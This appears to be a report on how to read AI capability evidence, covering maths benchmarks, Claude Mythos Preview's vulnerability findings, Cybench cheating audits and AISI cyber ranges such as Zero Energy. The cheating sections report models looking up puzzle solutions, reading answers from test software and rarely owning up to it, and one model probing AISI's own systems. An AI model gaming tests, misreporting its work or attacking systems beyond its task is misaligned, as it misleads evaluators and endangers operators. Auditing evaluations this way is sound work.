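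The 25% score overstated the performance of the o3 that customers would get by a factor of about two and a half, which matters for decisions about that model. But a forecaster who dismissed the score and concluded that AI was far from solving such problems would have been wrong within about a year. Neither error would have changed OpenAI's safeguards for o3, since its framework has no threshold for mathematics. OpenAI judged the released model to be below High in all three areas the framework covers.

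### How often to replace a held-out set

A held-out set needs replacing when its problems leak or when models solve nearly all of them. Methods such as Thresholdout limit feedback, which can delay leaks but not saturation. The original ARC-AGI puzzles, from 2019, lasted about five years. ARC Prize announced ARC-AGI-3 a year after ARC-AGI-2, and Astra had an almost perfect score on it within six months. A replacement schedule based on how long the previous set lasted would have been too slow each time. Epoch had once written that some of FrontierMath's Tier 4 problems might resist AI for decades.

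First Proof, a project that tests AI on research mathematics, uses new problems for every round and publishes them afterwards. For its third round, in October 2026, it ran five systems on ten problems over four days, and experts graded the anonymous solutions the following week. First Proof (2026) reports that the best system solved nine and that Astra on its own solved seven. The problems have little time to leak, but ten are too few to measure a success rate precisely. A system that solves nine of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 55% to nearly 100%.

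Nobody has the answers to unsolved problems, so no company can have privileged access to them. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) uses 68 open conjectures that Bloom chose. A model must prove or disprove each one in a form that software can check, on a budget of $300 per problem. Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Contamination is still possible in a weaker form, since part of a solution may already be in the literature. On its *FrontierMath* page, Epoch AI promises access on equal terms to the programs that check solutions to another set of unsolved problems, with no exclusive rights for any company. Tests this hard are less useful for monitoring gradual progress, because a model can improve a great deal before it solves its first problem.

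## Claude Mythos Preview and the evidence value of demos

In April 2026 Anthropic demonstrated what its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, could do by having it find previously unknown software flaws, which no model could have memorized. Anthropic kept it from general release, largely because of the model's skill at finding and exploiting such flaws. Much of the public evidence consisted of demos of a few striking finds from the thousands that Anthropic said it had.

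### What one success proves

If each of n independent attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 95% chance of at least one success in 300 attempts. When p is small, it takes about 3/p attempts to reach 95%, so a developer with enough money can get a demo from a very unreliable model.

Suppose an observer wants to know whether a model succeeds 50% of the time or 1% of the time. If the developer made one attempt and it worked, that result is 50 times as likely at the higher rate. If the developer made 300 attempts and showed one that worked, getting at least one success was almost certain at the higher rate, but still 95% likely at the lower rate. The demo then barely helps the observer distinguish between the two rates. It shows that the model can succeed, but the observer needs the number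 of attempts to learn how often it does.

Some demos misrepresent what the model did. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its Gemini model seemed to chat with a person about drawings and objects as they appeared on camera. Google had actually given the model still images and written prompts, then shortened its answers and the delays in the video. An exploit is harder to stage because other people can run it.

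One success can be enough for a safety decision, because an attacker may also make 300 attempts and use only the one that works. If an attempt costs $50 and succeeds 1% of the time, a success costs $5,000 on average, which is cheap for a way into a valuable system. This reasoning applies best to someone who searches a downloaded copy of a program, because nobody notices the failures and a working exploit is easy to recognize. It applies less well to attacks on a live network. If each failure carries a 5% chance of getting the attacker caught and stopped, a model with the same 1% success rate has only about a 17% chance of succeeding before that happens.

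### The flaws that Anthropic showed

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), the main public account, is by Anthropic's own researchers and describes a simple scaffold. The researchers put a program and its source code in an isolated environment and prompted the model, in about a paragraph, to find a security flaw. The model could read the code, run the program and test for possible flaws. Many copies worked in parallel on different files, starting with those the model had rated most likely to contain flaws. Another copy then judged whether each reported flaw was real and interesting.

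| Demo | Search behind it | Reported cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system | About 1,000 runs | Under $20,000 | A way to crash machines remotely |
| 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video program | Several hundred runs | About $10,000 | A crash that would be hard to turn into an attack |
| 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, an operating system | Several hours, hundreds of files | Not given | A working exploit that gives full control of a server |
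| Exploits for already patched flaws in Linux | 40 attempts, over half successful | Under $2,000 for one of the two shown | Full control for an ordinary user |

The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed. The full $20,000 overstates the cost of finding that one flaw, because the search also produced several dozen other findings. The runs looked at different files, so one success in 1,000 doesn't mean that each run had a 0.1% chance of success. A run that started on the right file may have had a good chance.

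The Linux demos have the most complete count of attempts and successes. The researchers gave the model a list of 100 known flaws, and it picked 40 that looked exploitable. More than half of its attempts on those 40 worked, and the researchers published the two they thought best demonstrated its abilities. Success was therefore common on targets the model had chosen itself. However, these flaws were already public, and in a few cases the model referred to published instructions for exploiting them.

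Carlini and colleagues write that the model found and exploited the FreeBSD flaw, and wrote the Linux exploits, with no human help after the first prompt. In web browsers, it found flaws and built the first stage of an attack by itself, but researchers then helped it make the attacks more severe. Carlini and colleagues also report that after several thousand scans of Linux, the model had no working attack that an outsider could launch remotely, and that it could not exploit a flaw it had found in software that separates customers on shared cloud servers.

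Anthropic chose the most interesting cases, but it could choose only from flaws that were already patched, fewer than 1% of its findings. Carlini and colleagues say the new exploits they could discuss were the simplest. The demos may therefore make the typical finding look better than it was and the best findings look worse.

### Thousands of findings and 198 reviews

Besides the demos, Anthropic claimed to have found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Outside contractors who manually reviewed 198 reports agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases and were within one level in 98%. If that held for the rest, Carlini and colleagues wrote, there would be over a thousand more critical flaws. But Anthropic had sorted the findings and sent the contractors the most severe ones, so the 198 were not a random sample.

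Anthropic published cryptographic hashes for some flaws that it could not yet describe. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and nobody can later substitute a different document with the same fingerprint. The hash proves that Anthropic had the file in April, but not that the file describes a real flaw, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge.

Security expert Bruce Schneier and David Lie made the criticism most clearly in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security. They called the published finds a "highlight reel" and pointed out that Anthropic had not said how often the model flagged sound code as flawed. They wanted companies to be required to disclose aggregate results. They considered Anthropic's decision to hold the model back evidence of seriousness and did not think the company was acting in bad faith.

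Anthropic later published much of what they had asked for. The first row below comes from Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, and the second from Anthropic's (2026) dashboard of findings by all its models.

| Count in 2026 | Candidate flaws | Reviewed by outside firms | Judged real | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May, Mythos Preview | 23,019 | 1,900 | 1,726 (90.8%) | 97 |
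| 2 November, all Claude models | 37,966 | 6,376 | 6,009 (94.2%) | 629 |

The 94% success rate covers only a sixth of the candidates. Echo, the company that compiled the May figures, thinks the reviewed findings were unlikely to be a random sample. The overall rate in November would be 16% if none of the unreviewed candidates were real and 99% if all of them were. Reviewing a random 200 of the unreviewed candidates would give the rate for that group to within about seven percentage points either way. The firms also count a flaw as real even if someone had already reported it or its maintainers are unlikely to fix it.

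Other users had more false alarms. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company, had a false positive rate of about 30% with Mythos and two other models. The rate dropped as the company gave the models more information about the software they were searching.

The severity ratings did worse. By May, 27 of the findings had entries in the standard public register of software flaws. Help Net Security reports that independent scorers and the software's maintainers agreed with the model's rating on 13 of them. The model had rated another 13 too high and one too low. One of the eight flaws it had called critical kept that rating. The overall agreement of 48% is far below the 89% among contractors, and chance cannot explain the difference. A likely reason is that the maintainers know how people install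 and use their software. Some of the attacks needed access that an outsider would rarely have, which is hard to tell from the code alone. So the claim of over a thousand critical flaws was probably inflated, even if most of the flaws exist.

### What the release decision rested on

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model attributes the restricted release to cyber findings, including that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers without help. Partners in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, including Amazon Web Services, Apple and Cisco, got access for defensive work. According to a footnote in the system card, the company's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the restriction. Because no capability threshold determined the decision, it depended more than usual on Anthropic's judgment of the evidence.

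In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) explain that exploit development was one of the main reasons for the careful release. They call the April search for new flaws a qualitative evaluation and write that no public exploit benchmark was hard enough for the model at the time.

However, Anthropic also ran systematic tests. One used 50 known flaws in the part of Firefox that runs web pages' code, with five attempts at each. Mythos Preview wrote a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts (72%), while the company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had succeeded twice in several hundred. In another test, each model got one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs. Mythos Preview took complete control of ten fully patched targets, and Opus 4.6 took control of none. Mythos Preview's success rate was about 0.14%, but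 an attacker who can afford 7,000 runs would care more about the ten successes than the rate.

These comparisons matter more than the demos do to the decision to restrict a model, because the developer needs to know whether the model would give attackers something they do not already have. A single success by the new model cannot establish that. The Firefox result is limited because every attempt started from a crash that someone had already found, the test left out some of the browser's defenses, and Anthropic ran it without outside replication. The gap could be smaller than 181 to two on a fully defended browser, but tuning or luck is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

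### Small models and the showcased flaws

The most widely cited challenge came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Fort, gave the code containing Anthropic's showcased flaws to small, cheap models that anyone can download or rent. All eight spotted the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments). The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model worked out the whole problem, but another declared the code robust. Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model.

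The eight models had an easier job than Mythos Preview. Fort gave them the one function that contained the FreeBSD flaw and told them where the function's data came from. Mythos Preview had searched hundreds of files. Fort acknowledged that his experiments did not show a small model finding and exploiting the flaw from start to finish. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overstated?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that skeptics widely cited his study as proof that Anthropic had greatly exaggerated the model's cyber capabilities.

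A reader then asked whether the models could tell when someone had fixed the flaw. Fort ran six of them three times each on the flawed code and the repaired code. They flagged the flawed code in all 18 runs and the repaired code in 12 of 18, so a warning was 1.5 times as likely when the flaw was there. If one function in a thousand had a flaw and the models had the same false alarm rate, a reviewer would face over 600 false warnings for each real one. The rate on ordinary code may be lower, since the repaired function still looks much like the flawed one. Fort published these results himself and argued that the surrounding system therefore has to filter a model's findings.

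Semgrep, another security company, tested the harder version of the task in *Needles and haystacks* (2026). It gave five publicly available models the whole file containing each flaw, with eight tries per model per flaw. None of the 80 tries fully identified the OpenBSD or the FreeBSD flaw. When given only the relevant function, the three leading commercial models recognized the FreeBSD flaw every time.

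A model that fails all eight tries could still have a true success rate as high as 31%, at 95% confidence, and an attacker could run it hundreds of times. Semgrep also did not test Mythos Preview under the same conditions.

The set-up seems to matter as much as the model. In Semgrep's test on whole files, Claude Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs. When the company Vidoc Security also tried to reproduce Anthropic's results, the same model found the flaw in all three runs, according to The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, while GPT-5.4 missed it every time. Vidoc argues in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that defenders should assume these abilities are already widely available.

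Fort then built a scanner that did not need anyone to point it at the right code. *System Over Model* describes how it passed each of about 35,000 files in the core of FreeBSD to a very cheap model, which looked for flaws and then reviewed each suspected flaw several times. Six models tested on the file with the showcased flaw caught it in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired version in only one of 18. This was not a held-out test, because Fort built the scanner after Anthropic had published the flaw.

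The full scan is better evidence. It produced hundreds of suspected flaws, and Fort reviewed the top 30 to 40 with the help of coding assistants. Some were real, though Fort does not say how many, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed at least one. All the work, including a scan of OpenBSD, cost under $100 in model fees. The scan shows that cheap models can find new flaws in well-tested software, which weakens the argument for restricting Mythos Preview because of its skill at finding them.

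Fort's results do much less to weaken the argument from exploits. His small models suggested ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none of them had to produce a working attack, and Fort thought Mythos Preview stood out from other models at building working exploits.

### Evidence after April

Later tests support the same distinction. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. It placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. The UK's AI Security Institute also found in its own evaluation that the model improved on earlier ones, including on simulated multi-step attacks.

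Cheng and colleagues report results from two of the newer benchmarks. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview ran its own code outside the browser engine's protections for 21 of 41 known flaws. No other model did so for any flaw in the standard set-up, although one did so for two with its own scaffold. Mythos Preview also succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, with a two-hour limit on each, while Opus 4.6 succeeded on 15. Anthropic ran the Claude models on both benchmarks, but outside academics led the work on the benchmarks, and ExploitBench's creators checked the transcripts. So the April demos had not exaggerated the model's lead in writing exploits.

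Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws. The number of serious flaws publicly recorded across 21 notable organizations rose to 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of its models to Project Glasswing, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent that much running them. A fair comparison would give an old and a new model the same budget and code.

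The closest thing to a hard test came from curl, a data transfer program that its developers had already scanned with several AI tools. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, wrote on his blog, daniel.haxx.se (2026), that Mythos scanned 178,000 lines of code and found one low-severity flaw. The other reports were false alarms, except for one problem that the team considered insignificant. Stenberg saw no evidence that Mythos was better than the earlier tools. Curl is about as unrepresentative as the OpenBSD demo, though, because earlier scans had left little to find.

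Some kinds of flaw that Anthropic could describe only vaguely in April now have public entries. Carlini and colleagues had written that Mythos Preview found mistakes in widely used cryptography libraries, the shared code that programs use to keep communication secure. Some would let an attacker forge certificates, which prove a website's identity. Anthropic's November dashboard lists flaws of this kind, including certificate forgery in the library wolfSSL and a way around certificate checks in another, Botan. The dashboard covers all Claude models, so Mythos Preview may not have found every one. The entries are still better evidence than a hash, because outsiders can examine the flaws themselves.

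### The full count behind 13 Erdős problems

In January 2026, Google DeepMind took a different approach to reporting and published counts that let readers follow the results through each stage. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes running an AI system on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's questions that a public database listed as open. A model filtered the answers first, and human experts then graded those that remained.

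| Stage | Problems | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 700 | 100% |
| Possible answer after the AI filter | 212 | 30% |
| Answer that experts could grade | 200 | 29% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 | 1.9% |
| Apparently new solution by the AI alone | 5 | 0.7% |

Experts found that 137 of the 200 graded answers were wrong. Another 50 were technically correct but did not address what Erdős had meant to ask, often because the wording in the database allowed a trivial answer. Eight of the remaining 13 problems already had solutions in the literature. A press release that described only the other five would have been accurate, but readers would not have known that the system had tried 700 problems.

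Terence Tao, a mathematician who keeps a public list of AI contributions to Erdős problems, has warned that people rarely report AI's failed attempts. A list of successes therefore makes the tools look more reliable than they are. Feng and colleagues followed his advice and stressed their full counts.

Even with these counts, the success rate is hard to state. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that 13 out of 700 is not a rate of proving open conjectures, because the 13 include solutions found in the literature and the database's "open" label does not guarantee that a problem is unsolved. The filter may also have discarded correct answers before any expert saw them. The number of new solutions has also fallen. Feng and colleagues reclassified one as a rediscovery within a week of first posting the paper, leaving five, and *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (November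 2026) gives the number as four. Feng and colleagues concluded that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

In mathematics, experts had to grade about 15 answers to find each useful one and 40 to find each that seemed new. An attacker with a list of possible exploits, by contrast, can often just run them to see which one works. A system with a 2% success rate could therefore be tiresome for research but dangerous for cybersecurity, so a developer that publishes a success rate should also say how much work it takes to recognize a success.

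## Cyber tests that overstate and understate ability

Many tests of hacking ability use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system, or takes apart a program or a cipher, to find a hidden string called the flag. Software can grade the result by checking whether the submitted string matches the flag. This check doesn't show how a model got the right answer, or whether a model that failed lacked the skill or ran out of time. In July 2026 researchers reported that over a third of the passes in their baseline runs on a popular set of these puzzles involved cheating. In December the UK's AI Security Institute reported that two OpenAI models had beaten a well-defended simulated network, but many of the successful runs were so long that they would have failed under a tighter limit on computing.

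### Puzzles with published answers

The Cybench benchmark consists of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. Competitors and organizers often post walkthroughs afterwards, so a model may have learned a solution in training. *Catastrophic Cyber Capabilities Benchmark (3CB)* (2024) argues that the field had no general measure of hacking ability that was safe from memorization, and introduces a test meant to provide one. An agent with internet access can also look up a walkthrough while being tested, even if its model's training ended before the competition took place.

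*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers, from the security company Dreadnode, ran 22 models on Cybench's 23 medium-difficulty puzzles, once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. They excluded one model's 23 runs under one set of instructions because it had ended most of them without trying, which left 1,495 to analyze. The scaffold let every model run code and search the web. An AI judge read every transcript, a program searched the same transcripts for suspicious actions, and a person settled the remaining disagreements.

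When the instructions did not mention cheating, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks. In 78 of those 210 passes (37.1%), they had searched for a published solution or looked for the answer in the test's own software. Counting those passes as failures lowers the pass rate to 26.1%. All but one of the models cheated at least once.

Nobody had told the models not to search the web in these runs, and a real attacker would search it too. But the web has no walkthrough for breaking into a particular company's network, so these passes are poor evidence of what a model could do against such a network.

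As a measure of ability, though, 26.1% is probably too low, because a model that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out. The other two sets of instructions help check this. One told the models to solve the puzzles legitimately, and the other listed forbidden actions and threatened automatic failure. For five of the models, the table gives the number of puzzles passed, with the number passed without cheating in parentheses.

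| Model | No mention of cheating | Told not to cheat | Threatened with failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 (8) | 20 (20) | 14 (14) |
| GPT-5.5 | 19 (15) | 17 (17) | 16 (16) |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 (2) | 11 (9) | 8 (7) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 (3) | 11 (10) | 10 (10) |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 7 (2) | 10 (6) | 5 (4) |
| All models, share of tasks | 41.5% (26.1%) | 42.2% (36.0%) | 36.6% (34.4%) |

Models that were told not to cheat passed about as many puzzles as before and solved 36.0% of the tasks cleanly. By that measure, cheating had inflated the average score by about 6 points, not 15. GPT-5.4 was the study's most extreme case, with five times as many passes as clean passes, yet it solved nine puzzles cleanly when told not to cheat. Claude Opus 4.8 could solve 20 of the 23 puzzles. A safety team that corrected its score by deleting the cheated passes from the model's first set of runs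 would have counted only eight and badly underestimated the model.

With one attempt per puzzle, luck can change a model's total by about four puzzles, according to Kouremetis and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8's rise from 8 clean passes to 20 and its fall from 20 to 14 under the threat of failure are both well outside that range. The threat may have discouraged it from taking legitimate steps. Among 22 models, though, a few large changes will happen by chance.

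Instructions did not stop the cheating completely, and eight models still had at least one cheated pass under the threat. Models searched the web for answers in 25 runs, down from 161, but they looked for the answer in the test's software in 20 runs, up from 15. Cutting off the internet would stop the searches, but it would also deny the model the manuals and security research that a real attacker can read.

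### Why other audits found less cheating

Hamin and Edelman of the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reported in November 2025 that cheating had produced a successful solution in 0.3% of the center's Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues note that the April 2026 Meerkat audit found cheating in 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%).

These percentages have different denominators. CAISI's is a share of all runs, and the equivalent for Dreadnode's baseline is 15.4% (78 of 506). Meerkat's is a share of successful runs, so it is comparable with Dreadnode's 37.1%. Even with matching denominators, Dreadnode's rates are about 50 times CAISI's and 11 times Meerkat's.

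Part of the remaining gap comes from different definitions of cheating. Kouremetis and colleagues counted a search as cheating if the query named the puzzle or the competition, whereas the Meerkat researchers required confirmation that the model had obtained a solution. A model that searched, found nothing useful and then solved the puzzle itself would count as cheating only in the first study. Such cases may be fairly common, since models failed the puzzle in 89 of the 167 baseline runs in which they tried to cheat.

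The choice of models probably matters more. CAISI searched old logs collected for other purposes, from models as early as GPT-4o. It found three cases of cheating by GPT-5 and one by o3, both among its most capable models, and none by the others. Only DeepSeek-R1-0528 appears in both studies. It never tried to cheat in Dreadnode's runs, and CAISI did not catch it passing a puzzle by cheating. Dreadnode also gave its models purpose-built search tools, while CAISI's models found walkthroughs using general coding tools.

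CAISI found more cheating on its version of CVE-Bench, in 4.8% of logs. In that test, a model has to use a known software flaw to produce a particular effect on a server, but the grader checks only for the effect. Some models produced it by cruder means, without using the flaw. All of CAISI's figures are lower bounds.

Developers seldom publish such checks. Kouremetis and colleagues reviewed reports from the seven companies whose models they had tested. Four evaluate cyber capabilities, and none of those reported auditing the results for cheating. Anthropic had described Cybench as saturated because Claude Opus 4.6 passed nearly all of it. In Dreadnode's baseline runs, the same model passed 20 of the 23 puzzles, 15 of them without cheating. With more time and attempts, it might have solved nearly all of them legitimately, so Anthropic's unaudited score is not necessarily inflated. Calling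 a test saturated also pushes a developer towards caution, because the developer can no longer use that test to rule out a capability.

### Rule-breaking in the UK's tests

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found intermediate rates of attempted cheating when it checked five models in July 2026. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as going outside a task's scope or breaking its explicit rules. An AI monitor counted the attempts, whether or not they succeeded, and may have missed some.

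Three models appear in both AISI's and Dreadnode's studies. In Dreadnode's runs, they tried to cheat on an average of 41% of tasks when the instructions did not mention cheating, 20% when told not to cheat, and 6% when threatened with failure. AISI's average for the same three models is 12%. AISI's tasks come with rules, which may explain most of the difference from Dreadnode's 41% baseline.

Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models AISI tested described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and often didn't mention it in their reasoning. AISI staff therefore review the transcripts by hand for every capability evaluation they publish. To the best of their knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

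Transcripts can also reveal ability that a score misses. AISI once set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The model being tested ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. The attempt failed, but AISI writes that it could have worked if those systems had been less secure. An automatic grader would have recorded only a failed task, although the attempt is some evidence of how the model might behave during a real attack.

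### The same tasks with better tools

Two teams got very different results from the same tests in 2024. In April, researchers at Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests. In some of them, a model had to read a short program with a memory flaw and find an input that would trigger it. The best score was 5% on the tests of buffer overflows, a common memory flaw, and 24% on a more advanced set. Meta's researchers concluded that language models were still far from disrupting this kind of attack.

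Two months later, Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for software flaws, ran the same tests with a scaffold called Naptime. The models could now browse the code, run Python scripts and watch the program in a debugger. They could also reason at length, have each answer checked automatically, and make several independent attempts. The best scores rose to 100% and 76%.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tools, because extra attempts also raise scores. But even 20 independent attempts per task could raise an average success rate of 5% to at most 64%, so the tools and extra reasoning must have contributed substantially. The tasks were small exercises, and a perfect score on them was far from a dangerous capability. Still, this measurement error is far larger than the inflation Dreadnode found. Anyone who treated 5% as the limit of what models could do would have been wrong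 within two months, with models of the same generation.

### How success grows with the computing budget

Even with a good scaffold, a test can understate a model's ability if it ends too soon. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, AISI and the security company Irregular concluded that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. Around 8% of AISI's short cyber tasks were solved only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. The latest models scored even higher with budgets above 100 million. The Decoder reports a similar pattern in software engineering, where success on tasks rose by about 25% when the budget went from one million tokens to ten million.

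Even an eight percent loss may be important, because the tasks that take longest are probably among the hardest, and those matter most for a capability threshold. Testers can look for signs of this problem by plotting success against budget. If the curve has levelled off, a larger budget would probably add little with the same scaffold. If it is still rising at the limit, the score is only a lower bound. Dreadnode stopped each run after 30 minutes or 1,000 steps, so even its clean scores may be too low.

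AISI also moved from public puzzles to cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic and represented defensive monitoring poorly. One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company, and completing it would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress at that limit.

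Mythos Preview failed a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, so AISI did not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment. AISI later received a newer version of the same model. It finished The Last Ones six times, up from three, which could easily be luck. But it also finished Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A developer that had used the first Cooling Tower result to rule out the ability to attack industrial systems would have been wrong about the newer version.

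Both ranges were also easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders or defensive software, and setting off an alert carried no penalty. AISI therefore could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system.

### The Zero Energy result

AISI designed its next test, Zero Energy, to answer that question. It simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, and many recommended protections. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, it has no planted way in. The models started on a machine connected to the network but had no network login details, and their only instruction was to gain administrative control of the research section.

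AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had succeeded in every completed run. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports 12 of 12 runs for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains that an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run. Leaving that run out makes little difference, since counting it as a failure would still give 11 of 12. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply a true success rate of at least 78% at 95% confidence, under the conditions of the test.

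*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports medians of 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168 per run for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. If AISI had stopped GPT-6.2 Astra at 50 million tokens, at least half of its successes would have become failures. Its run of 5 hours and 18 minutes, apparently the fastest, cost about $50, which is roughly 20 million tokens at the median run's price per token. With a limit of 10 million tokens, AISI would probably have recorded few successes or none.

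Several conditions made the network easier to attack than a real one with the same design:

- Automated protection ran on the machines, but no person or AI system responded to the attack.
- AISI had turned off a set of Windows protections, including one that guards login details, because they did not work well in the simulation.
- The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models pass off their connections as coming from inside the network. They could then reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones.

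Other conditions may have held the models back. The simulated company had no real users to deceive and none of the neglected old systems most organizations accumulate. AISI noted that a better scaffold, a larger budget or a human guiding the model could improve the results. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models.

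### Why AISI still supports a "Critical" rating

Despite these conditions, AISI said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet its Critical threshold. A model can meet that threshold by devising and carrying out new end-to-end attacks on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal". The threshold does not require anyone to be defending the target at the time. Zero Energy tests something close to this, since the models had a goal but no attack route planted for them to find. They formed and tested hypotheses about the defended systems and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

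The router mistake weakens the evidence in one respect, because it let the models skip the first stage of the attack and so AISI did not observe a complete attack from outside the network. But the mistake cannot have made the test easy, since GPT-5.6 Sol, the comparison model, failed every time. Repeating the test with the router fixed would show how much the extra access helped.

Irregular's outside evaluation, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, reached a more limited conclusion. It reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws in a range of targets, but did not successfully attack "fully hardened targets". The two evaluators may mean different things by "hardened". Irregular also found that GPT-6 Astra was barely better than GPT-5.6 Sol at avoiding detection, with average success of 52% against 51%, while the scores for network attacks and for finding and exploiting flaws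 both reached 100%. Detection mattered little in Zero Energy because nobody was there to respond, but it could end an attack on a company with alert security staff.

AISI's evidence therefore strongly supports concluding that the models have the capability OpenAI's wording describes, but it is a much weaker basis for estimating how often they would succeed against a defended company. It did not change either model's rating, because OpenAI had already classed both as Critical when it released them.

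### What a score needs beside it

GPT-6 Astra's cyber scores vary widely. Besides the perfect score on the public version of ExploitBench, OpenAI reported 39.0% on a version rebuilt from flaws from the previous three months, and 42.4% on ExploitGym. With Irregular's 52% for avoiding detection and AISI's 11 successes out of 11, the results could suggest anything from a mediocre model to a nearly unstoppable one. They can all be accurate because they cover different tasks under different conditions.

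Before comparing a score with a capability threshold, a reader therefore needs to know at least the number of attempts, the computing budget, the model's tools and access, and whether anyone checked the transcripts for cheating. Three of the tests above differ on nearly all of these points.

| Test | Attempts | Budget | Tools and access | Transcript check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (Kouremetis and colleagues) | 1 per puzzle under each instruction | 30 minutes or 1,000 steps | Code and web search | AI judge and pattern search, with people settling disputes |
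| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview (AISI) | 10 | 100 million tokens | Access to a weakly defended network | Manual review |
| Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra (AISI) | 12 | Median run used 73.1 million tokens | Network access without login details, plus the router mistake | Manual review, under AISI's stated policy |

The threshold also has to specify some of these conditions, or a developer can choose them after seeing the results. A median Zero Energy run of either Astra model would meet a threshold that allows an attacker $500 for computing, but probably not one that allows $20. OpenAI's threshold doesn't specify a budget.

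## Biology uplift trials and the choice of analysis

Biological thresholds usually concern what a person could do with a model's help, not what the model can do alone, so developers test for them partly with uplift trials. These trials are expensive, and because they are usually small, the result can depend on which statistical test the researchers choose. In January 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 gave no statistically significant help with planning a biological attack, but acknowledged in a footnote that a simpler analysis would have found a significant gain.

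### OpenAI's trial of GPT-4

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a trial with 50 biologists who had PhDs and laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet, and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. Each person worked alone on five written research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Nobody did any laboratory work, and most people finished in about three hours.

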